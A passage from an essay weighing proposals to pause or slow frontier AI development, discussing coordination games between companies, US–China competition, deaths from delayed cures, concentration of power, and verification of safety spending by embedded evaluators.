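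A few of the comments come closer to Garreau's kind of growth. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI observes that societies have been developing laws and institutions to govern human intelligence for longer than anyone can remember, and would like them to have some time to do the same for AI. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of Inherent, thinks people need time to understand what happens when many of them use advanced AI together. Both want people to learn something, but people can learn it as a society, with the minds they already have.

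A year or two would be far too short to produce the enhanced people Yudkowsky hopes for during a halt. It better suits Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan to speed up safety research relative to other AI research. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. A delay that long might leave room for some human enhancement, but Lifland, too, wants to use the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

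### Rivals, lost benefits and wasted time

Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If the comparison is accurate, each company gains by racing whatever the others do, and will keep racing unless someone penalises it. But some signatories seem to have a different game in mind. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expects coordination to become possible once people in America, China and all the companies see that the others also want to slow down. He is right if each would prefer to slow down when the rest do, and races only because it does not trust them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but have to settle for hares if anyone leaves.

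Trustworthy inspectors may be enough to solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma. Embedded evaluators are such inspectors, so they will achieve most if the companies' leaders are sincere about the danger, and much less if some privately hope to win the race.

Competition between states is harder to deal with. Suppose America is one year ahead of China and safety research takes eight years. America could slow down alone for about a year, but would then have to give up its lead or speed up again with most of the work undone. Lifland thinks the American lead is much too short for the delay he wants. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

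Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. He would preserve the American lead by keeping advanced chips from China and protecting models from theft, so that democratic countries could slow down and be careful with less risk of being overtaken. But these measures also give China a reason to distrust him, which makes it harder to persuade China to slow down too. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper that Romero quotes, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

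Delay would also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. If we make the same generous assumption as for Yudkowsky's longer halt, that AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a two-year delay would lead to about 110 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Pacing would lead to fewer deaths than this because research on cures would continue. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can still reasonably object to the delay.

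Slowing AI also has a political drawback, since whoever controls its pace gains power over everyone who wants to use it. Luke Drago, who works at the AI company Thinking Machines and signed the July statement, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in the hands of a few. He still signed because he thought people would design a worse system if they had to do it in a crisis.

Finally, people may waste the extra time. If companies continue their research but release the results later, as Musk expects, the most powerful systems will exist just as soon, but fewer outsiders will be able to examine them. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared a similar outcome if governments regulated only publicly released models. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets brief, well-intentioned attention before everyone returns to the race, and she wanted companies to shift more resources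 to safety research.

Outsiders could check whether that happens. Companies could publish the share of their staff and computing power devoted to safety, and the embedded evaluators could confirm the figures before and during a slowdown. If the share did not rise, patients would wait longer for new medicines while the companies did little more to make AI safe.
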